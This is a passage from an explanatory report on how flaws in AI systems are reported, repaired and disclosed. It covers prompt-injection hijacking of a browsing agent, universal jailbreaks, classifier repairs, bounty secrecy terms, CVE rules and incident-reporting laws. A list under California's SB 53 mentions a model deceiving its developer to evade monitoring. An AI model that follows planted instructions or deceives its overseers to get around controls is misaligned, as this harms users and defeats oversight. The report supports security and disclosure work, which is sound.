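A repair can also be very fast. In July 2025 the US government's CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and uses a computer on its user's behalf. The testers found two conventional security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. When the testers combined these flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach during that session and posed as the user on websites where the user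 was logged in.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It doesn't say what it changed, but engineers can break such a chain by fixing any one of its flaws, and the conventional ones would have been the easiest to fix. CAISI was also already working with the company, so its report probably didn't have to wait behind others.

AISI's work with OpenAI on biological misuse lasted longer, from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to three kinds of repair:

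- Engineers changed the product, for example to close gaps through which text could enter or leave without passing moderation.
- Staff corrected the way the system enforced OpenAI's policies.
- OpenAI gave some classifiers extra training.

According to VentureBeat, red teams found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI's engineers wrote fixes before the launch. OpenAI says AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger during the work.

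CAISI and AISI also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the company patched the prompt injection weaknesses that the testers found. One universal jailbreak exploited the way the safeguards were built, so Anthropic restructured the system to deal with the whole class of attacks. This is probably the change from separate classifiers to a single one that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Anthropic gives no dates that would show how long any of these repairs took.

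Most of what is public about this work comes from the two companies. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access to both companies' systems, and NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, says the findings led to concrete improvements. Both refer readers to the companies' posts for details. An outsider therefore can't tell how many reports the companies rejected or how many reported flaws they left unrepaired.

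Governments can also help build safeguards. Anthropic developed a classifier for nuclear weapons questions with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and has deployed it on conversations with Claude. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum. Other companies would still have to build their own versions, but they could start from Anthropic's approach.

### Retraining the model

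Retraining is the only repair on the list that acts directly on a behavioural flaw, because it changes the model's weights. OpenAI retrained the agent in Atlas, its web browser. Digital Watch's *Atlas agent mode fortifies OpenAI’s ChatGPT security* reports that the company trained an AI attacker to search for prompt injections that worked, then trained the agent's model to resist them. The update also strengthened the safeguards around the model.

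Training a model to resist attacks has the same weakness as a classifier, since the model may learn to resist only the attacks it has practised on. Three of the 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study worked by training models on known attacks, and none of the 12 was robust. A program that keeps inventing new attacks, like OpenAI's, should give broader protection than a fixed collection, but it will still miss attacks it cannot discover.

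Retraining can also disturb unrelated behaviour. If the email agent learns to distrust every instruction it reads on a web page, it may stop following a recipe when its user asks it to order the ingredients. The company has to test the whole model again before releasing it, which is one reason to leave this repair for the next planned version and rely on a classifier or fewer permissions until then.

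### Checking that the repair works

Staff can start by replaying the report with the finder's exact text and settings. If the attack fails in all of *n* tries, the highest success rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If the repaired email agent forwards nothing in 40 tries, its true forwarding rate could still be as high as 7%. Staff would need about 300 tries with no forwarding to lower that upper limit to 1%.

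If the original attack fails when replayed, that shows only that one wording has stopped working, so the next step is to vary the attack. For the agent, staff could translate the planted sentence, move it from a web page to a calendar invitation, or change the requested file. They should keep some of these variants out of the classifier's training data, or they will be testing only whether it has memorized them. Cunningham and colleagues did this by testing their probes only on jailbreaks from people whose work had never been used in training.

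Prepared variants are still easier to withstand than a person who can see what fails and try something else. The two system prompts that stopped 99% of ready-made attacks would have passed any test that only replayed known attacks. A company can ask whoever found the flaw to attack the repaired system. ESET discovered a new flaw in the first patch for the Secure Boot program this way. OpenAI and AISI made this routine. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again.

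The repaired system also has to remain useful. A classifier that blocks everything would pass every attack test, so staff need to test it with harmless requests too, especially ones that resemble the attack. For the email agent, these would include legitimate requests to forward a message.

A repaired flaw can return when another part of the system changes. A new model has different weights, a new tool may open another way for private data to leak, and an engineer may loosen a classifier because customers complain about refusals. Some repairs don't carry over to a new model. For example, a probe reads the internal numbers of one model, so the company has to train a new probe for the next one.

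Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which they save and rerun after every change. An AI company can save each confirmed attack with its variants and its success rate, then rerun the set whenever it changes the model, the system prompt, the classifiers or the tools. Cattell and colleagues proposed something similar for accepted reports. OpenAI has come close to this by testing its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks that AISI found. The set needs new variants from time to time, because a system that has trained on the old ones will keep passing even if the general weakness is unchanged.

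### Hosted models and released weights

Microsoft could repair EchoLeak for every customer at once because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. Sudo runs on users' own machines, so each machine needed an update. An AI company that hosts its own model doesn't have to wait for users to install an update, provided it applies the repair everywhere it offers the model, including the phone app, the API and any older versions still on sale.

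A developer can't repair every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone may download the weights. The developer can publish a corrected version, and websites can remove the old one, but they can't delete or alter the copies that people already have. People who want the flawed version can keep it and share it.

Most of the faster repairs don't reach these copies either. Account bans, system prompts and classifiers are outside the weights, so a person who runs the model at home can run it without them. Refusal training is inside the weights, but the same person can weaken it by training the model further, and then no longer needs a jailbreak.

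A company that offers an open-weight model to its users can still make repairs that help protect them. Two of the three models in Peng and colleagues' experiment had open weights, and the classifier was a separate model that screened their inputs. If the travel company had built its booking assistant on an open-weight model, it could add a classifier or remove the assistant's access to email. But each company has to make its own repairs, and someone who finds a flaw may have no way of knowing which companies use the model.

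Whether a flaw gets repaired in a copy of a model depends on who is running that copy. The operator and the user usually both want to fix a flaw that allows prompt injection. When someone jailbreaks a model on a home computer, the operator is the person asking for forbidden help, and so has little reason to install a repair. Some people will run a released model with no safeguards at all, so a developer that plans to release weights has to decide beforehand whether the model would be too dangerous in that state.

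## Publishing findings and notifying authorities

After a company has repaired a flaw, or done what it can, it has to agree with the finder on what to tell the public. Publication warns people who depend on the product. After Aim Security and Microsoft described EchoLeak, administrators knew that an outside email could carry hidden instructions to Copilot, and they could limit what Copilot read. Publication also lets other researchers test a repair. Because an earlier team had published its attack, Zhang and colleagues could look for what the remaining log-probabilities still leaked. Finders also get credit when their work is published, and a planned publication date gives a slow vendor a deadline.

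The same article can help attackers, and a published jailbreak helps them more directly than most published code flaws do. An attacker who read Mirch's account of the sudo flaw still needed an account on a vulnerable machine, but anyone who reads a working jailbreak can paste it into a chat window. Warning the public about a jailbreak is also less useful. If a jailbreak gets a chatbot to help with weapons, most of the people endangered don't use the chatbot and can't protect themselves by changing a setting. The victims of a prompt injection usually are users, who can stop an assistant from reading outside email until the company fixes the flaw. The case for publishing details early is therefore stronger for prompt injections than for jailbreaks.

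### How an embargo should end

Fixed disclosure deadlines, such as Project Zero's, work for code flaws because a patch normally removes them, but a behavioural flaw in an AI system may never have a final fix.

Suppose a researcher reports a universal jailbreak on 1 March. By 20 March the company has a new classifier that blocks all 300 test attempts, which use rewordings of the jailbreak that staff kept out of the training data. Those rewordings probably succeed less than 1% of the time, but somebody may think of a different one in April, so the company can never prove that the flaw is gone.

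| How the embargo ends | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | The company can't delay publication by working slowly | The jailbreak may still work that day |
| After a mitigation | Attackers get a method that mostly fails | The company may decide alone what is good enough |
| With a summary that leaves out the working prompt | The public learns which models were affected and for how long | Outsiders can't repeat the test, and an expert might rebuild the attack |
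| Never | The finder gives attackers nothing | Nobody outside can check the repair, and attackers may find the jailbreak anyway |

OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) asks people who find security flaws to keep the details private until there is a solution or "sufficient mitigation", after which the company will work out a publication date with them. OpenAI doesn't define "sufficient". A finder could propose a test when she sends her report, such as 300 failed attempts using new rewordings of the attack prompt, so that both sides know what they are waiting for.

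A fixed publication date works better for a summary of a jailbreak than for the prompt itself. The finder could agree to keep the prompt private, and the company could agree to let her publish a summary after 90 days, whether or not the flaw had been fixed. She would name the affected models, describe the kind of help she obtained, and give the success rates before and after any fix. If the jailbreak produced weapons instructions, she would still keep the prompt secret, but if it only made a homework tutor write essays, she could publish everything once the fix was in place.

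Developers often need less than ninety days to fix a flaw in a hosted model. After Amazon's report on Fable 5, Anthropic had a new classifier in under three weeks. When Anthropic finds flaws in other organisations' software, it aims to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch. A similar period would suit a jailbreak that a classifier can block. Retraining or redesign can take longer; EchoLeak took four months to repair. When a jailbreak affects several companies, a fixed date also prevents the slowest from delaying public disclosure.

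Waiting for a repair before publishing a flaw in an open-weight model makes little sense, because the repair will never reach every copy. The developer needs some time to warn the companies it knows are running the model. After that, keeping the flaw secret mainly prevents other operators from adding their own protection.

### The biology bounties' non-disclosure agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic require permanent secrecy in their biology bounties. Anthropic lets participants reveal that its programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not disclose the test questions, details of the classifiers and models, other participants' names, or any jailbreak, even a resolved one. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely, including jailbreaks that the finders aren't allowed to describe.

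OpenAI has used its secrecy clause since its first campaign in July 2025, and repeated it for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The clause covers all "findings", a word broad enough to include the fact that a jailbreak exists. OpenAI also requires an agreement in the continuing programme, but the public invitation doesn't state the terms.

The companies have a good reason to keep the prompts secret. A published prompt could help somebody build a weapon, and nobody could take it back. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram is training its members to jailbreak models, and that some former members were willing to use chemical or biological weapons. A jailbreak that one company has fixed may still work on another company's model or, with small changes, on the repaired one. The test questions also have to stay secret, or people could prepare for them and attackers could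 learn what the companies consider dangerous.

These arguments justify hiding the prompt, the model's answers and the questions, perhaps permanently. They are much weaker reasons to hide that a jailbreak existed, which models it affected and how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar division, in which an agreement would cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Finders could also tell government institutions and any other company whose model has the same flaw.

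Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the current terms protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They don't have direct evidence of the companies' motives, but the danger of publishing a prompt can't fully explain why the terms forbid mentioning fixed jailbreaks even in outline.

Broad terms may also drive away good testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Hacker News comments on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty were mostly critical. One commenter, who worked on similar problems, wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. A few complaints don't show how many skilled people stay away, but those who refuse to sign can still post their jailbreaks on X, as many already do. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny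 the Liberator's post about Fable 5 included screenshots and what was supposedly the model's system prompt.

The main difficulty with the narrower terms is deciding what counts as a general description. Saying that an attack hides a request inside a story would do no harm, since everybody in the field knows that trick. But a new method might be simple enough to give away in one sentence. An independent specialist could read each summary before it is published, with a deadline so that the review can't become another way to delay publication. The exception for governments carries less risk, because officials can receive a prompt in confidence.

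Companies could publish statistics without changing these agreements. Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* already tracks the checking and disclosure of flaws that Claude models find in other people's software. A similar page could show how many jailbreaks of Claude people have reported to the company and how long the fixes took.

### Anthropic's terms for cyberattacks

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, people who report a cyber jailbreak through the Fable 5 programme may publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. In its separate bounty for ordinary security flaws, Anthropic supports the finder's right to publish and promises never to restrict finders from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* includes the same promise.

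These rules for security flaws still give Anthropic a lot of control over when findings are published. The bounty asks finders not to tell the public or any third party until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may. It refers them to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines but sets no deadline of its own for this confirmation, so a slow reply could delay publication.

Anthropic also has a reason to delay publication while a jailbreak still works. Under its draft severity scale, publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed could raise the jailbreak's rating, because attackers could then obtain it more easily. This is a good reason to delay publication only until the jailbreak is fixed.

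Anthropic has loosened confidentiality rules before. Partners in Project Glasswing at first had to keep the software flaws they found confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says critics feared that this left smaller organisations exposed to attack. In May 2026 Anthropic began letting partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public if they followed responsible disclosure practices (Quartz, 2026). The flaws were in other organisations' software, and its makers couldn't fix them without being told. The same argument for sharing applies to a jailbreak that also works on another company's model.

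### When an AI flaw gets a CVE number

A CVE number gives a published flaw a permanent record. The organisations that assign these numbers, called numbering authorities, include many vendors, such as OpenAI, which assigns them for its own products. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), an authority should assign a number if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its remit that somebody has published or is expected to publish. It can't refuse solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. It should assign a number even if there is no fix, and lean towards assigning one if it still can't decide after a good-faith effort.

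These rules are favourable to AI flaws, but another rule may exclude jailbreaks. An authority normally shouldn't treat getting past an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability. The rules don't name jailbreaks, but a classifier that screens for dangerous requests is arguably such a method. The exception is a specific mistake in how a company built the detector. For example, if a programming error made the classifier skip every attached file, that error could get a number.

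Earlier cases fit this distinction fairly well. In 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to get malware past Cylance's detector. CERT/CC published a note about it, but the flaw never received a CVE number, according to Cattell and colleagues. A flaw in Proofpoint's email protection did receive one, CVE-2019-20634. The system revealed scores that an attacker could use to train a copy of its model, and the fix limited the information the system gave out. Cattell and colleagues also list CVE-2023-29374, a flaw that let an attacker run code on another computer through a language model.

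OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour from its CVE policy. It generally assigns CVE numbers only for flaws in software it distributes, not for flaws on its own servers. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number even though customers had nothing to install. A similar leak in ChatGPT would probably not get one from OpenAI.

OpenAI's practice makes some sense if CVE numbers are mainly used to tell customers to update their software. But customers may also want to know that an attacker could have read their data last month. Finders can challenge a refusal through the CVE Program. If a vendor declines to assign a number to a published flaw, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the CVE system has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

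NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. NVIDIA says that an attacked model is usually working as designed, and that the real fault is in an application that gives people too much access or fails to screen their inputs. In its view, a CVE for a model would only repeat that all models are open to certain attacks. NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model sabotaged through poisoned training data, because users can identify those particular weights and stop using them.

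This works well for stolen data, where the company can change the application's permissions. It works less well for a jailbreak, because a model that answers a weapons question after its developer trained it to refuse isn't doing what it was built to do. NVIDIA also has an interest in how people count flaws, since it makes software for AI systems as well as chips. But the people who run the CVE system seem inclined to agree with it. Minutes from the CVE Board describe a draft guide on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers, written by a working group that thinks most problems arise in applications rather than in models.

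CVE records are most useful when the affected product has versions. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 vulnerabilities in which the way a product builds its prompts keeps the model from distinguishing users' text from the developer's instructions. The newest, published on 13 October 2026, is in GitLab, a platform for software projects. An administrator running version 19.4.1 can see from the record that 19.4.2 fixes it.

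That list doesn't include every prompt injection or jailbreak with a CVE number. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes guidance that jailbreaks and instructions planted in outside material may belong under a different type of weakness. A transferable jailbreak would be even harder to track. If it qualified for a CVE record at all, four affected companies that share no code could each have a separate one.

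### AVID, MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database

Three other collections accept AI problems that don't fit the CVE system. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, records weaknesses in AI systems, including ethical and performance problems. MITRE ATLAS organises known attacks by the attacker's aims and methods, with case studies and possible defences. The AI Incident Database groups news articles and other reports about the same harmful event.

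Longpre and colleagues found that AVID and the AI Incident Database allow public disclosure of new reports, while ATLAS's reporting system does not. ATLAS's form is for incidents, so AVID is a better place to report a flaw that hasn't been exploited.

Suppose a school uses the homework tutor and hears that pupils on another site have jailbroken a similar product. It could look in all four places:

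| Record | What the school might learn | What would probably be missing |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Which version of the surrounding software to install | The jailbreak itself |
| AVID | Whether somebody has documented a weakness in the underlying model | Whether the tutor's maker has repaired it |
| MITRE ATLAS | How this kind of attack works and how to defend against it | Whether this tutor is vulnerable |
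| AI Incident Database | Whether similar products have harmed pupils | Technical details, and flaws that nobody has noticed or reported |

The school may not be able to tell from even a detailed entry whether its own tutor is safe. Unlike the GitLab administrator, the school probably can't see which version it has, so it can't check that version against the entry. It would have to ask the tutor's maker or test the product itself. An AI company could help by publishing the dates when each flaw began and stopped affecting its service.

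### What companies have to tell authorities

Companies can choose whether to publish most AI flaws, but laws in the European Union and the US require them to report some serious events to officials.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | To whom | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents | A national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours |
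| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Serious incidents | The national market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, with a separate 24-hour rule for imminent danger |
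| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar incidents | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026. After the 24-hour warning, the manufacturer must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning that a flaw is being exploited, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do.

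An unexploited flaw doesn't trigger this duty, though anyone may report one voluntarily. If the rules had applied in 2025, Mirch's discovery of the sudo flaw would not have required a report. But a company selling Linux would have had 24 hours to send a warning once it had reliable evidence that attackers were using the flaw in its product.

The Act covers products and the remote computing they need to work, so it probably applies to a chatbot's phone app and the servers behind it, but it may not cover a chatbot available only through a website. It is also unclear whether a criminal's use of a jailbreak would count as exploitation, which the Act defines as a malicious actor exploiting a flaw in a system without the owner's permission. A criminal using his own account has permission to use the chatbot, but not to bypass its safeguards.

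Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the AI Act as an example of governments starting to require incident reports. The article covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring and critical infrastructure. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A flaw that could cause such harm doesn't count as a serious incident until the harm occurs. Reports are usually due within 15 days, but the limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

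The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect before then. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system anyway.

**General-purpose models.** The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for the most powerful models, which it presumes to include those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can choose to follow the code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories promise to report within two days if their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. Companies that haven't signed still have the legal duty, but not these exact deadlines.

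A jailbreak reported before anyone uses it isn't a serious incident. But if it undermined a company's argument that its model was safe enough to sell, the code would require the company to update the safety report it gives the AI Office.

**US state laws.** California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

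- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

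Only the last kind of incident can count before anyone has been hurt. An unused jailbreak doesn't qualify, because the deception comes from the person typing the prompt. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's law has a similar list of incidents.

None of these laws specifically requires a company to report a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm, even if it gets a model to give instructions for a biological weapon. The company can voluntarily tell a government body such as CAISI. If it doesn't, a finder who reported the jailbreak through a biology bounty would probably need the company's permission to tell officials herself. The exception for governments that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would let her warn officials without making the prompt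 public.

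## How far research and repair prevent exploitation

People report, repair and publish flaws to stop attackers from using them. Repairing a flaw prevents harm only if attackers would otherwise have found and used it, the fix reaches the people at risk before attackers exploit the flaw, and the attackers have no other way in that is just as easy.

These conditions are hard to check even for a well-documented flaw. Nobody has publicly reported attacks on the sudo flaw from before its repair, but three months after publication, CISA listed it as exploited. CISA didn't say whether the attackers found the flaw on their own or learned of it from the published accounts. If they found it on their own, the repair protected everyone who had installed it, but if they learned of it from the accounts, the research helped them attack people who hadn't updated.

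### Six events in a disclosure

*Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?* (Householder and Spring, 2022) proposed judging disclosure by the order in which six events happen. Each event has a letter, which is lower case until the event happens and a capital afterwards.

| Letter | Event | Date for the sudo flaw |
|---|---|---|
| V | The vendor knows of the flaw | 3 April 2025 at the latest |
| F | A fix is ready | 9 June |
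| D | Users have deployed the fix | Different on every machine |
| P | The public knows of the flaw | 30 June |
| X | Code that exploits the flaw is public | 4 July at the latest |
| A | Somebody has seen attacks | 29 September at the latest |

On 10 June, sudo's developers had a fix for the flaw but had not yet shared it. The flaw was not public, no exploit had been published, and no attacks had been observed (state VFdpxa). By 4 July, both the flaw and an exploit were public, and a Fedora machine without the update was exposed, though still no attacks had been observed (state VFdPXa).

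Only 32 of the 2⁶ = 64 combinations of the six events are possible. A vendor must know of the flaw (V) before it can prepare a fix (F), and the fix must be ready before users can deploy it (D). As CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model* explains, these three events can therefore occur in only four combinations: vfd, Vfd, VFd and VFD, where a capital letter means the event has happened. The other three events can each have happened or not, which gives eight combinations and a total of 4 × 8 = 32 states.

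The same rule cuts the number of possible orders from 720 to 120. The model also assumes that a vendor immediately learns anything the public learns, and that the public immediately learns of any published exploit. That leaves the 70 orders listed in CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD*. The best order, V, F, D, P, X, A, satisfies all 12 of the model's preferences about which events should come before others. If a sudo user updated after the exploit became public but before the attacks, the order satisfies ten of the 12. If the attacks came before the update, it satisfies nine.

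A vendor might get a good order by luck, so the model needs a baseline. It treats every event that is possible at a given moment as equally likely to come next. At the start there are four: the vendor learns of the flaw, the public does, someone publishes an exploit, or attacks begin. Three of these lead to the vendor knowing before any attack. After that, the fix and the first attack are equally likely to come first. So the chance of having a fix ready before the attacks is

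3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, or 37.5%

By the same reasoning, the chance of having a fix before the public knows is only one in nine. CERT/CC's *Discriminating Skill and Luck in Observations* then defines skill as

(observed share − share expected from luck) ÷ (1 − share expected from luck)

A score of 1 means events always happen in the preferred order, and 0 means the vendor does no better than luck. A vendor that learned of 70% of its flaws before attacks began would score below zero, because luck alone would give 75%.

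CERT/CC's *Observing CVD in the Wild* applies this to 2,694 flaws that Microsoft patched between March 2017 and May 2020. For 2,655 of them, or 98.6%, Microsoft had a fix before there were known attacks, which gives a skill score of 0.977. For 2,610 it had a fix before the public knew, for a score of 0.965. (CERT/CC gives 0.986 and 0.969 as the overall scores, but those are the raw shares, before the correction for luck.)

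These scores make Microsoft look almost perfect, mainly because attackers ignore most flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) counted 9,246 flaws that 13 large American organisations published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, there was evidence that attackers had used 221 of them, or 2.4%. A vendor that never fixed a flaw before attackers used it would still be credited with a fix "before attacks" for the other 97.6%. With 97.6% as the baseline, Microsoft's 98.6% gives a skill score of only about 0.4. This figure is rough because the two sets cover different companies and years, but it is consistent with Mosk's finding that attackers were already using 57% of the 221 flaws when the public learned of them.

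CERT/CC acknowledges that "skill" in Householder and Spring's score includes everything that might improve the result, including a shortage of attackers, so the score doesn't measure how much harm disclosure prevents. It also notes that the model treats deployment as a single moment, although a fix reaches machines gradually. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) tested the model on a more varied set of flaws and found less skilful disclosure, though still better than chance.

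### Whether flaws run out

If a program has an almost endless supply of flaws, fixing one just leaves attackers to find another. Eric Rescorla raised this concern in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). Using public records of flaws in several products, including Windows NT and Red Hat Linux, he checked whether people found fewer flaws as each product aged. He found no clear decline and couldn't rule out that the rate stayed constant for years. Because publishing a flaw also leads to attacks on unpatched machines, he questioned whether looking for flaws was worthwhile.

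Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter replied with *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. They traced each flaw reported over seven and a half years and 15 versions to the version that introduced it. This let them study the old code separately, because flaws in new code can hide a decline in the old ones. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported fewer flaws in the original code over time. But the decline was slow, and half of the flaws found in that code went undiscovered for at least 2.6 years.

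The study is good evidence that repair can make unchanged code safer. But a falling number of reports can also mean that people are looking less, or that their tools can't find the remaining flaws. For example, AI tools have recently found many flaws in curl, a program that people had examined for years. The 13 organisations in Mosk's study published flaws at a fairly steady rate until early 2026. By June, after their staff got a better tool, the monthly number was more than four times the 2025 average.

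*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) uses the theory of computing and finds little support for the idea that the remaining vulnerabilities are few enough to find and fix. It recommends putting more effort into distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand a successful attack.

AI developers are in a worse position than OpenBSD's developers. Ozment and Schechter could track the same lines of OpenBSD code for years, but each retraining changes a model's weights, so a model may have no old, well-tested part where flaws could become rarer.

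### How often two people find the same flaw

Even if flaws never run out, fixing one helps if an attacker was about to find the same flaw. The benefit therefore depends on how often different people independently find the same flaw (the rate of rediscovery), and the two best-known estimates differ considerably.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept for its own use. The exploits targeted flaws that the vendors didn't know about. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after the group first had it, and outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a year.

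*Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) searched more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL for cases where two people had reported the same one. It estimated that 15% to 20% were found by a second person within a year.

Part of the difference comes from the samples. The private group wanted exploits that would last, so it had reason to look where others didn't. Browsers, in contrast, are searched by thousands of people, many of whom use the same tools. Neither study observed attackers directly. Herr and colleagues counted people who reported their findings, and Ablon and Bogart were mostly limited to discoveries that became public. Both studies miss attackers who find a flaw and keep quiet, so the true rates are probably higher.

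An invented example shows what such rates mean for a single flaw. If attackers find it at a constant rate of 0.02 a month, the chance that they find it within *t* months is

1 − e^(−0.02*t*)

A vendor that fixes the flaw within three months runs a 6% risk that attackers find it first. If the flaw stays open for 36 months, the risk is 51%. The published estimates can go into the same formula:

| Source of the rate | Found within a year | Found within 3 months | Found within 36 months |
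|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | 5.7% | 1.5% | 16% |
| Herr and colleagues, low estimate | 15% | 4% | 39% |
| Herr and colleagues, high estimate | 20% | 5% | 49% |
| Invented rate of 0.02 a month | 21% | 6% | 51% |

At any of these rates, a three-month embargo is fairly safe, but leaving a flaw open for years is risky. However, the rates all predate AI tools that can search code well. If such tools tripled the invented rate, attackers would find the flaw within three months about 16% of the time and within 36 months about 88% of the time. Repair would then prevent more exploitation, but a three-month embargo would be riskier.

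Nobody appears to have published rediscovery rates for jailbreaks comparable to those for software flaws. A second team independently discovered the log-probability leak in OpenAI's and Google's APIs at about the time Carlini and colleagues were reporting it, though a single case proves little. Rediscovery is probably more common for jailbreaks than in software, because many people try to jailbreak popular chatbots and share their techniques.

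### Attacks before and after publication

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş searched records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before the public knew of them. As Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise the results in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), the secret attacks went on for between 19 days and 30 months, and for 312 days on average. After a flaw became public, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

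These numbers support both sides of the debate over disclosure. Keeping the flaws secret didn't protect people from hidden attacks that lasted most of a year, but publishing the details drew far more attackers, who targeted anyone without the patch. Ending the hidden attacks is a real benefit only if most people can get the fix at about the time the details are published.

Publication also makes vendors work faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) found that, at any given moment, a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch was about two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Other work by Arora, which Mosk cites, found that both publishing a flaw and releasing its patch make attacks more frequent in the short run. Publishing early therefore brings both the patch and the attacks sooner. An embargo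 with a deadline is meant to make vendors patch quickly without prompting those early attacks.

A fix is usually available before a flaw is made public. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that the fix preceded publication in 86% of its 312 cases. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) looked at Maven, a system through which Java programmers share components. About 82% of flaws had a fixed release by the time they appeared in the US government's vulnerability database. For the other 106 flaws, projects that used the affected component had to wait weeks or months for a fixed release.

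Microsoft (2015) made a stronger claim, that when finders report flaws privately, attackers exploit almost none of them before customers get a fix, and very few even afterwards. It gave no figures, and as a vendor it was arguing for more time to fix flaws. Its own record from 2017 to 2020 is consistent with the claim, but attackers would have ignored most of those flaws anyway, and victims don't notice every attack.

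Defenders have very little time to respond to the flaws that attackers do use. Charrier and Weiner, whose figures Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report, tracked 138 exploited flaws that became public in 2023. Ninety-seven were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before a patch was available. The average time to exploitation was five days.

Such averages depend heavily on a few dates that may be wrong. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement, 40% of the "exploitation" dates were the dates when somebody published exploit code. Many other dates are when a catalogue added the flaw, sometimes in a batch of hundreds. Of the 3,758 exploited flaws in their final data, only 590 had dates for both the attack and the patch. They then removed the batches and the cases where they couldn't tell which date came first, which left 366. In 59 of these, the patch came after the first evidence of attacks,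 by a median of 7.6 days. In the other 307 it came earlier, often because a catalogue had listed an old flaw years after its patch.

None of the 3,758 records included the date when someone told the vendor about the flaw, so nobody can use them to count attacks during an embargo.

### More flaws found, the same number of attacks

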